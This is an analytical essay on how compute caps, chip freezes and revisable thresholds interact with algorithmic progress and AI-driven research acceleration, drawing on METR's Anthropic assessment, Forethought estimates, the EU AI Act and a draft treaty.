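Once the research equation reaches a steady state, efficiency grows at r times the growth rate of experiment compute. If training compute and experiment compute both grow at the same rate as a laboratory's total compute, effective compute grows at (1 + r) times that rate. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons grew at a constant rate, and so did OpenAI's research and development compute, as far as Whitfill and colleagues could reconstruct it from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. The ratio between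 the two rates was therefore constant, so if compute growth halves, time-horizon growth halves as well.

This requires that a given percentage increase in training compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage. They tested this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models within each family share algorithms but differ in compute. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They measured Llama's on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

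On logarithmic scales, the relationship between training compute and the length of tasks a model can complete was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with a similar slope in each family. A single shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the groups of models and benchmarks. Correcting for the Llama models having trained on the same amount of text whatever their size raised that to 94.9%. On the fitted slope, ten times more training compute makes the tasks a model can complete about 2.8 times longer.

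The test supports only half of the argument. Because it holds algorithms constant, it cannot show whether algorithmic progress depends on compute. A model in which algorithms improve 3x every year regardless of compute would pass it equally well. With training compute growing 4.5x a year, that model predicts that halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by 29%, not 50%. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not distinguish their model from others with the same straight line. Their case for 50% rests on the research equation and on the assumption that compute is the only input to research.

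They also modelled the case where algorithmic progress depends on researchers as well as compute. With estimates for OpenAI (an exponent of 0.67 on labour, returns to research of 0.95 and staff growing 1.6x a year), halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by about 45%, close to the compute-only result. The models differ more under a complete freeze. If compute had been growing 4.5x a year, progress continues at about 13% of its old speed with the same parameters, but eventually stops in the compute-only model. The worked example also gives 13%, because algorithms provide 42% of the growth in effective compute and keep 30% of their pace.

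Whitfill and colleagues argue that staff growth would slow along with compute growth because the same investment pays for both. This is plausible when a company runs short of money, but less so under a law that limits chips and not hiring, because companies might use the money saved on chips to hire researchers. Their projection therefore fits a funding slowdown better than a legal freeze.

The forecast concerns a slowdown of that commercial kind. It uses OpenAI's projections of its computing budget up to 2030, as The Information reported them, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 pace. The projected compute stays near the old trend until about 2028 and then falls below it. Under this forecast, agents reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the old trend implies.

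Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. If a milestone was n years away when growth fell to a fraction f of its old rate, the delay is n × (1/f − 1). With growth halved, a milestone one year away is delayed by a year, and one five years away by five. The delays would be longer if extra compute brings diminishing returns, and the largest models in the test showed some sign of that. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for it, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

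The forecast's dates are less trustworthy than its mechanism. The baseline assumes that time horizons double every seven months, but the doubling time has been closer to four months since 2024. The forecast also assumes that algorithmic progress adjusts immediately when compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues defend this by saying that the adjustment is half complete within months, and that a slowdown delays this point only slightly.

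How quickly efficiency growth settles at its new rate depends on how fast research effort, S, grows. Half the adjustment takes ln 2 divided by the continuous growth rate of S. If effort grows as fast as compute, at 4.5x a year, that is between five and six months. In the worked example, it is 19 months before the freeze and more than five years once effort is growing only 14% a year. Using the settled rate from the first day of a freeze therefore overstates the freeze's effect in its early years.

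### Freezing compute in the AI Futures Model

One projection from the debate over the data-centre moratorium does include the adjustment. It used the model described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), and its milestone is the "automated coder", an AI system that can do all the coding in AI research. With no freeze and the parameter values of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, the automated coder is projected to arrive early in 2030. In the freeze runs, both training and experiment compute stop growing at one of two dates.

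| Growth of compute stops | Automated coder arrives | Wait from that date without a freeze | Wait with a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | about 3 years | about 12 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 1.2 years | about 2.2 years |

Starting the freeze two years later cuts the delay it causes from nine years to one. Applying the first run's fourfold slowdown to a freeze in 2029 would overestimate the wait by more than two years.

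The main reason is that a freeze stops growth but lets laboratories keep the chips and algorithms they already have. At the rates used earlier, effective compute grows 13.5x a year, so a capability 3.2 years away at the start of 2027 needs about 4,100 times more of it. By the start of 2029, the remaining gap is about 23x. Once training compute stops growing, algorithms have to close the rest of the gap, and 23x is small enough that a slowdown in algorithmic progress has little time to build up.

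The gradual slowdown adds to this. One of the model's developers reconstructed the 2027 result by hand and estimated that algorithmic progress would fall slowly towards 30% of its old rate, averaging about half the old rate over the first twelve years. The worked example also gives an average of 50% over twelve years, but 79% over the first two. If a freeze begins close to the milestone, the remaining work is therefore finished while algorithms are still improving at most of their old rate.

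However, the worked example gives longer waits than the AI Futures Model. With effort growing 14% a year, the capability in the example arrives 16.7 years after a 2027 freeze and 4.2 years after a 2029 freeze. Two differences probably explain most of the gap. In the AI Futures Model, AI systems take over part of the research as they improve, which the example leaves out. The model also assumes that growth will slow even without a freeze, from 3x a year now to about 2x by 2030 for experiment compute and from 2x to 1.5x for the workforce, so a later freeze removes less growth.

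The 2030 baseline may be out of date, because AI Futures Project has since moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder to before late 2029. If the automated coder is closer than the runs assumed, a freeze at the start of 2027 would begin nearer to that milestone, and the delay would be shorter than nine years.

Two runs also can't show all of the model's uncertainty. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, against 8 in Kwa's simpler version. Kwa found that one parameter, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the projected arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That shift is more than twice the delay caused by the 2027 freeze. Quoting only the difference between two runs doesn't avoid the problem, because the delay depends on how far away the milestone is. Forecasters need to test the freeze against early and late baselines and report the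 whole range.

### Errors in projections of this kind

An easy mistake with the research equation is to change β without changing the growth rate of effort. With β at 0.4 and effort growing 55% a year, the equation gives steady progress of 3x per year. If β falls to 0.2 and effort grows at the same rate, progress speeds up towards 9x per year, so the two results assume different histories and can't be compared directly. Effort has to grow 25% a year for a β of 0.2 to fit the same past, which is why the tables above change both together.

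Another error is to start from a rate that includes gains from larger training runs. A freeze on run size ends those gains at once, but in the equation they decline slowly over years, so the projection understates the early effect of the freeze.

Projections also go wrong when they compare a policy with an exponential trend that never slows, because compute growth may slow without any policy. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors also want to see returns on one expansion before they pay for the next. On the recent trend, a company would own a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but these delays would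 move that date closer to 2035.

If slower building halves the growth of research effort in the worked example, the thousandfold gain takes 9.7 years without any policy, up from 6.3 on the old trend. A chip freeze that stretches it to 12.9 years therefore adds about three years. A comparison with the old trend would suggest six or seven, because it includes the delay that slower building would have caused anyway.

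The 34-year figure also assumes that research effort stops growing everywhere, so it would be badly wrong for a freeze in one country whose laboratories can still read foreign papers.

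## Allowing for AI systems that do the research

In the worked example, research effort comes from people and experiment compute, so it stops growing when chips and hiring do. But AI systems already do part of the research at the leading companies, so a better algorithm also lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and they find the next improvement sooner. This loop, often called recursive self-improvement (RSI), can raise the rate of algorithmic progress above its past value with no new chips and no change in the law.

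### When the loop sustains itself

The research equation gives the growth rate of efficiency as g = θ × S / A^β. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling algorithmic efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. Let p be the exponent on research labour, so that twice as many researchers multiply research effort by 2^p. Labour then grows in proportion to A, S grows in proportion to A^p, and the growth rate becomes

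g = constant × A^(p − β)

Each doubling of A multiplies research effort by 2^p and makes further improvement 2^β times harder. With labour as the only input that grows, the ratio p/β is the returns to research, r. If r is above 1, the extra research effort more than makes up for the harder ideas, so the loop sustains itself and progress speeds up. Progress slows if r is below 1.

The next table applies this to the worked example, with β at 0.4, progress starting at 3x per year, and chips and human staff held constant.

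| r | Time to a 10x gain | Time to a 100x gain | Time to a 1,000x gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI researchers) | 3.4 years | 12.1 years | 33.8 years |
| 0.2 | 3.1 years | 9.6 years | 23.1 years |
| 0.5 | 2.7 years | 6.9 years | 13.6 years |
| 1 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.2 | 1.9 years | 3.5 years | 4.8 years |

The row for r = 1 matches the fixed-rate projection. Once AI systems do the research, algorithms will keep improving 3x a year under a freeze only if r equals 1, and nobody has given a reason to expect that.

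Even a loop that doesn't sustain itself can speed up progress a great deal. At r = 0.5, the thousandfold gain takes 13.6 years instead of 34. If chips and staff keep growing, a loop with r below 1 multiplies the steady exponential growth rate by 1 / (1 − r), so r = 0.5 doubles the rate, turning 3x per year into 9x. When r is above 1, the model eventually gives infinite efficiency, after 11.4 years at r = 1.2. That is impossible, so a realistic version needs a limit on how good algorithms can get.

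### What Forethought's estimate rests on

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates r for this loop, with a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It counts software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. The estimate starts from a figure for computer vision and adjusts it five times.

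| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency per doubling of computer vision researchers | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms also make each AI researcher more capable (×2) | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains (×1.45) | 4 |
| Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit new scales of hardware (×9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits (−0.5) | 1.2 |

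The range runs from a third of the median to three times the median. Forethought treats equal proportional steps within it as equally likely, which by itself puts the probability that r exceeds 1 at about 60%. That probability follows from a judgement about the range, so it is not additional evidence.

Several of these figures could easily have been different. The starting figure leaves out researchers' compute and has the other weaknesses described earlier. The doubling in the second row is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The factor of 9/16 is the ratio between two halving times for image recognition, nine months and sixteen months. Forethought attributes the difference to the scale of hardware, but Erdil and Besiroglu gave other reasons. The MIT team's rates for pre-training at small and frontier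 scale give a factor of 0.44 instead. With that factor, and the same proportional fall in the last step, the median is about 0.93, just below the threshold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimated returns of about 1 for staff and compute combined, which allows a rough check. If labour accounts for 0.55 of the total exponent, the returns to labour alone are about 0.55. Allowing for more capable AI researchers multiplies this by 1.7 to 2.5, giving an r between 0.94 and 1.4. The evidence is too weak to show whether AI research is above or below the threshold of 1.

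Forethought's forecast depends less on r than its emphasis on the threshold suggests. It assumes AI systems supply the 900-fold increase in labour from its interviews while compute stays constant. Software progress then speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. One of the calculations behind this estimate uses an exponent of 0.5 on labour, or 0.3 for extra researchers working in parallel because they partly duplicate one another's work. Researchers working 30 times as fast then give a 5.5x increase, and 30 times as many researchers give 2.8x, for a combined 15x.

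With Forethought's median values, p is 0.3 and β is 0.25, so each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Most of the extra progress comes from the initial jump in speed. Software supplies about half of all AI progress in the model, so an eightfold speed-up that lasts a year brings four years' worth of progress even if r is exactly 1. Forethought gives a probability of about 60% that more than three years of progress would fit into one year, and about 20% for more than ten. Progress would slow again as software neared its limits, which Forethought places 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first such AI. The largest part of that distance is a guess about how much better a learning system could be than the human brain.

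The model also uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, which puts no upper limit on the jump. Forethought adds that weaker AI systems may already have found the easy improvements by the time full automation arrives. Partial automation matters more for forecasting the rate over the next few years, and there is now some evidence about its effect.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts and staff surveys, and they interviewed about 15 people. Their conclusions are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact the published version and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

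METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

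Anthropic's earlier figures were lower. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Its August risk report put its models below that threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. A system card for a Haiku model estimated about 1.7x, or 1.9x with the newest internal models included.

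These internal models are the main change. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and they score higher than anything it has released. One could still argue from the public models alone that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos and then returned to its old pace, but the trend stays steep when the internal models are included. The move from 1.7x to 1.9x is well inside METR's interval, so the newer estimate is weak evidence that Anthropic crossed its threshold between September and November. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

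METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when the data include other laboratories' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Before METR published, Benjamin Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic may simply have caught up, because its models used to lag on Epoch AI's index. METR accepts that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. METR also gives reasons its estimate might be too low, such as signs that some growth rates have risen again recently.

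Staff reports suggest a larger effect on individuals than on the company. People using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Both figures come from informal polls and interviews. In June, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

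A twelvefold productivity gain for individuals is compatible with total progress running about twice as fast. If labour has an exponent of 0.55, twelve times the labour makes algorithms improve 3.9 times as fast. Algorithms contributed 42% of the growth in effective compute at the rates used earlier, so total progress would run 2.2 times as fast. If the true productivity gain is only 4x, that falls to about 1.5 times. The rough match with METR's estimate is encouraging, but it depends on the polls being accurate.

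### What a doubling means for the yearly factor

METR's estimate covers capability as a whole, but a calculation about a cap needs the part due to algorithms. It can start from the rates used earlier, 3x a year for algorithms and 4.5x for training compute. If compute growth has not changed, all the extra speed must come from algorithms, broadly defined to include data and post-training.

| Speed-up in capability | Basis | Implied algorithmic progress | Time to close a thousandfold gap |
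|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | Lowest of METR's benchmark analyses | 3.9x per year | 5.1 years |
| 1.4x | Other laboratories' models included | 8.5x per year | 3.2 years |
| 2x | METR's central judgement | 40x per year | 1.9 years |
| 3x | Upper end of METR's judgement | 550x per year | 1.1 years |

The first two rows are within the usual range of 3–10x, and the other two are far outside it. The last row is probably not a believable rate, but it shows how strongly the answer depends on assuming that each order of magnitude of effective compute adds the same number of points to the index. METR notes that the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where progress may be faster than elsewhere. The 1.4x row is the safest guide for forecasting the whole industry, since the steeper figures describe one company.

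Even so, a forecaster who fixed the rate at 3x in 2025 may already be using too low a number, since the rate can rise without any change in policy.

### Whether the loop is strong enough to run away

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, argues that on current data the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure of strength corresponds to r, then r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop would raise the steady rate of algorithmic progress by 11% to 25%. He still expects very rapid progress, and says he could be wrong.

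He argues, in part, that AI systems are much less reliable at real research than at benchmarks. In data OpenAI published on its internal research tasks, its models, working without human help, succeeded on 86% of those that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks they could complete 80% of the time were about 15 minutes long, and July was no better than the average. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for converting index scores into METR's time horizons would predict about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, sixteen times as long. A chart from Anthropic shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks, but completing none alone.

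These data are good evidence against full automation in the immediate future. They are weaker evidence of how much AI helps people who stay in charge, and staff told METR that this kind of help was the main cause of the acceleration at Anthropic. OpenAI's figures also end in July, just as Anthropic was finishing the first of the three internal models behind METR's steeper line.

METR's doubling and Naam's weak loop can both be right if most of the doubling is a one-off gain from adopting new tools. A laboratory that gives every researcher a capable assistant speeds up once, whatever the value of r. It keeps speeding up only if the resulting algorithms improve the assistants enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research, or if people keep handing over more of the work. A year of faster progress at one company isn't enough to tell which of these is happening. METR saw no bottleneck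 that would stop further gains over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.

Forecasts by people close to the subject have tended to be too low. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. This is reason to give the larger values some weight, but it does not show that r is above 1.

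### How much of the speed-up needs chips

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use compute too. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to buy them more chips, because each idea has to be tested. When he counts that extra compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half.

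He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a company raises both by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which roughly matches his result.

Which way of counting to use depends on whether chips are restricted. If they aren't, it is reasonable to credit AI with the whole effect, since the company bought the compute because AI had made it more useful. Under a restriction, the company could not have bought it. At METR's central estimate, the algorithmic part of progress runs about 3.4 times as fast as before. If that came from equal increases in labour and research compute, a law holding research compute at its old level would have cut the speed-up to 3.4^0.55, or just under 2x. Algorithms would then improve about 8.5x a year, compared with 40x without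 the law. Tadepalli concludes that his result favours rules that limit research compute.

### Two effects on a cap

A cap on the size of training runs does little to restrain the loop, because it does not limit how many AI researchers a company runs. If algorithms were improving 3x a year when lawmakers chose the cap and AI then raises the rate to 8.5x, a margin that should have lasted 6.3 years lasts 3.2. Even a law that froze all chips and hiring to stop the research workforce from growing would leave the loop running, as the first table shows, because each efficiency improvement lets the same hardware run more AI researchers.

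The argument for the opposite effect is that AI researchers need chips to run and human researchers do not. If a laboratory with human staff loses nine-tenths of its research compute, it keeps 10^−0.45, or 35%, of its research effort under Greenblatt's formula. If AI systems supply all the labour, the same cut removes nine-tenths of both the researchers and the experiments, leaving 10% of the effort. A laboratory that automation had made 3.4 times as fast would then run at about a third of its speed before automation, roughly the same as an unautomated laboratory after the cut. The fall might be somewhat smaller, because people could take back some of the work.

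AI systems that do research also compete with experiments for chips. In the same formula, a laboratory with a fixed number of research chips does best by using 55% of them to run AI researchers and 45% to run experiments. When people did the research, every chip could run experiments, so automating their work without adding chips would more than halve the number available for experiments.

A weak feedback loop can't make up for a severe cut in compute. With r at 1.2 in the worked example, the speed of progress grows as A^0.08, so regaining a tenfold loss of speed would take an efficiency gain of 10^12.5, more than a trillionfold. The dependence on compute is therefore the stronger effect under a cap that removes most of an actor's chips. The loop is stronger under a mild freeze at today's level or a limit on run size alone, and such a cap will probably lose its effect sooner than a rate measured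 before 2026 implies.

Developers can also limit how they use AI models to improve later ones. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. The company also delayed the start of its next large pretraining run by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check either step, and that Anthropic decides which research is exempt as safety work.

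The 14-day wait would have a small effect even if Anthropic followed it strictly, because its researchers would keep using the previous model in the meantime. Suppose a new model arrives every six weeks and provides twice the effective labour of its predecessor, as the staff polls suggest happened once. Algorithms would improve 1.46 times as fast with the new model as with the old one, so losing that advantage for a third of the time would slow algorithmic progress by about a tenth. Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. If new models arrived every six weeks, laboratories would then always do research with a model at least one generation old.

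## Setting a limit that does not rest on one rate

Nobody drafting a cap today knows how fast algorithms will improve. Pre-training might improve by about 1.5x a year under a cap on run size, the usual assumption is 3x, and finished models at the frontier may already be improving by 10x or more. Rule-writers can plan for all three rates by having officials revise the limit as evidence arrives or lower it on a timetable. They can also restrict research that improves algorithms, or limit a model's capabilities instead of the compute used to develop it.

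### Giving officials the power to revise

The best-known compute threshold now in force is in the European Union's AI Act. Officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP in total to train it, and the developer then has extra duties to test the model and reduce its risks. Developers may exceed the threshold if they meet those duties. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same class because of its capabilities, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A developer who reaches the same capabilities with less compute can therefore still face the extra duties.

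The article also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, which explains the purpose of the rule, describes the figure as an initial threshold that benchmarks should supplement.

Neither passage settles whether the number should go up or down. To mark a constant level of capability, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. Lawmakers chose 10^25 FLOP in 2023, so after three years it would be about 3 × 10^24 if algorithms improve 1.5x a year, 3.7 × 10^23 at 3x and 10^22 at 10x. The threshold has to rise as developers use more compute if it is meant to pick out only the largest models of the day. If training compute grows 4.5x a year, the threshold would be about 9 × 10^26 after three years.

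Governments have mostly pushed for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare their own companies. Some experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also favoured a revision, along with a way for developers to contest the label. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25.

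A delay in revising a compute threshold matters more when algorithms improve faster. The table shows how much the effective compute of the largest training run below the threshold grows before officials revise it.

| True rate | Officials act after 30 days | Officials act after two and a half years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x per year | 3% | 2.8x |
| 3x per year | 9% | 16x |
| 10x per year | 21% | 316x |

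The European threshold was two and a half years old when Bertuzzi wrote his 2026 article. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto on that council. Officials could therefore respond to a sudden discovery within days, but either government could undo the response by withholding its vote, and the government whose companies were closest to the limit would have a reason to do so.

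Officials also need to measure how quickly algorithms are improving. Under the draft, developers would have to report every training run above 10^22 FLOP before starting it and hand over the code and data for inspection. Officials could ask for copies of the resulting models, and the draft provides for testing them. Comparing models of the same size from year to year would show the rate of improvement at the scales the cap allows, though it would miss discoveries made in secret projects. No published estimate measures that rate for finished models.

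### Lowering the ceiling on a timetable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in Time magazine in March 2023 that governments should cap training compute and lower the cap over the following years to compensate for more efficient algorithms. A timetable is appealing because the limit tightens without a new agreement each time.

MIRI's draft treaty of 2025 has no such timetable. Scher and colleagues instead start the cap at 10^24 FLOP, a little below the 3 × 10^24 that DeepSeek used for its V3 model, partly to leave a buffer against algorithmic progress. As a precedent, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits on warship size forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of ships. The buffer is thin, because developers could match DeepSeek-V3 with a legal run after 2.7 years if algorithms improve 1.5x a year, after one year at 3x and after less than six months at 10x.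 Scher and colleagues don't think DeepSeek-V3 is dangerous, so the margin before a legal run could produce a dangerous model is larger, but nobody knows by how much.

Suppose the true margin is a thousandfold, and compare a cap that stays where it is with one that falls 3x every year.

| True rate | Margin after five years, fixed cap | Margin after five years, cap falling 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
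| 1.5x per year | 132x | 32,000x |
| 3x per year | 4x | 1,000x |
| 10x per year | none (gone after 3 years) | 2.4x (gone after 5.7 years) |

A timetable for lowering the cap exactly offsets algorithmic progress only at the rate it assumes. If algorithms improve faster, the timetable makes the cap last roughly twice as long in this example, but the cap still eventually fails. If they improve more slowly, the cap bans training that nobody meant to ban. With algorithms improving 1.5x a year, repeating a run that was legal on the first day would take 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP after five years, but the cap would have fallen to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

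That second error is more likely if the policy works. A cap on chips should itself slow algorithmic progress, as the projections above suggest, so a timetable based on the pre-cap rate will tighten too quickly.

A limit that keeps falling would also eventually restrict ordinary hardware. The draft allows unmonitored runs of up to 10^22 FLOP and up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Those 16 chips would take about a week to use that much compute. If the FLOP allowance also fell 3x a year, then after five years a single H100 could use it up in about 11 hours. The number of chips allowed outside monitored facilities would shrink from 16 to one in 6.8 years at 1.5x a year, 2.5 years at 3x and 1.2 years at 10x. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and think it would be wrong to try.

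A timetable for lowering the limit works better as a default than as a prediction. Under the draft treaty's procedure, the limit stays where it is if the council deadlocks. If it instead fell each year unless the council voted to hold it, a deadlock would tighten it, and a government that opposed the cut would have to produce the evidence. This is more cautious, but developers would have good reason to complain if officials blocked harmless work only because two governments couldn't agree.

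### Restricting the research

A law can also try to lower the rate itself. Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds of work: better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered machines, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Officials would monitor some of this research and prohibit the rest. Governments would have to stop anyone in their territory from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

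One of their reasons is that a steady average hides jumps. They cite the estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer reduced the operations needed by 7.2x, about two years of progress at 3x a year. If progress were steady, officials would have plenty of warning before a cap failed, but a jump might come with almost none. A jump of this size matters most to those who planned for slow progress, because it uses up nearly five years of margin if they assumed 1.5x a year but only ten months if they assumed 10x.

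The draft has a less intrusive measure that would catch some of these jumps. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would read the training code before the run began. A researcher might still discover a better method, but nobody could legally use it in a large run until officials had considered it. The list would not apply to smaller runs, even if a new method made them dangerous.

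Rationing chips would not easily prevent discoveries either, because a team could repeat every experiment in the transformer paper 250 times within the allowance for a single unmonitored run. The draft therefore relies on monitoring people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and they propose interviews, tracking of researchers' jobs and resident auditors from the United States and China. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large hidden effort but concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers might go unnoticed.

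The "born secret" rule of 1946 is a precedent in American law. It classifies information about making nuclear weapons from the moment anyone thinks of it. Courts have never settled whether the rule is constitutional. The government sued a magazine in 1979 to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Research on AI training is far more widespread than bomb design was, and much of it has ordinary commercial uses.

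The faster algorithms would otherwise improve, the more progress a research ban has to prevent. A thousandfold margin lasts 15 years only if algorithms improve by no more than about 1.6x a year. If they would otherwise improve 10x a year, the ban has to prevent 80% of progress, measured in orders of magnitude. At 3x a year it has to prevent 58%, and at 1.5x the margin lasts 17 years without a ban. Nobody has measured how much progress a ban would prevent.

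If AI systems do much of the research, watching human researchers is not enough. ChinaTalk includes a limit on using AI to automate AI research among the restrictions a government might choose. Enforcing one would be difficult because, as Scher and colleagues point out, inspectors can tell much more easily whether somebody is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing forbidden research. Training needs far faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors can use slow cables to block training while still allowing models to run. They have no similar way to tell whether a running model is improving a training method or fixing a website.

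### Limiting a measured result

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. That treaty limits the explosion itself, so a better bomb design doesn't get around it. A limit on FLOP is more like a limit on uranium, because better algorithms can get more capability from the same amount of compute. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they use compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

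In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that falls between the two. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested that laboratories agree on a level of perplexity, together with other measurements, that they will not pass until they can understand and monitor AI systems well enough to reach a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

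Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. As the model reads a passage, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). If it gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/4 in another, its perplexity over those two tokens is the geometric mean of 2 and 4, or about 2.8. This is the same perplexity it would have if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely options each time. Log-perplexity is the natural logarithm of this number, here 1.04, and is the pretraining loss used in scaling laws.

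OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*). The second column below assumes natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
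| 0.76 | 2.1 | A recent model | New results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Expected next | Unknown |

A developer can't get around a perplexity limit by training more efficiently, because better algorithms and better data lower perplexity just as extra compute does. A mistake about the rate of algorithmic progress changes when laboratories reach the limit, but hardly changes how well a model at the limit predicts text. Suppose laboratories agree on the perplexity that today's methods would reach with 100 times more compute, and training compute keeps growing 4.5x a year. They reach the limit after 2.4 years if algorithms improve 1.5x a year, 1.8 years at 3x and 1.2 years at 10x. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, preferred perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

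The main objection is that perplexity misses post-training. Teaching a model to reason at length makes it far more capable but leaves its perplexity unchanged, as Pachocki acknowledges. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own chart shows that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved markedly from GPT-5.3 onwards. On the capability scale in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, a gain that would have taken about 500 times more training compute at the paper's average conversion rate. If the chart is right, a perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have permitted nearly all of that gain.

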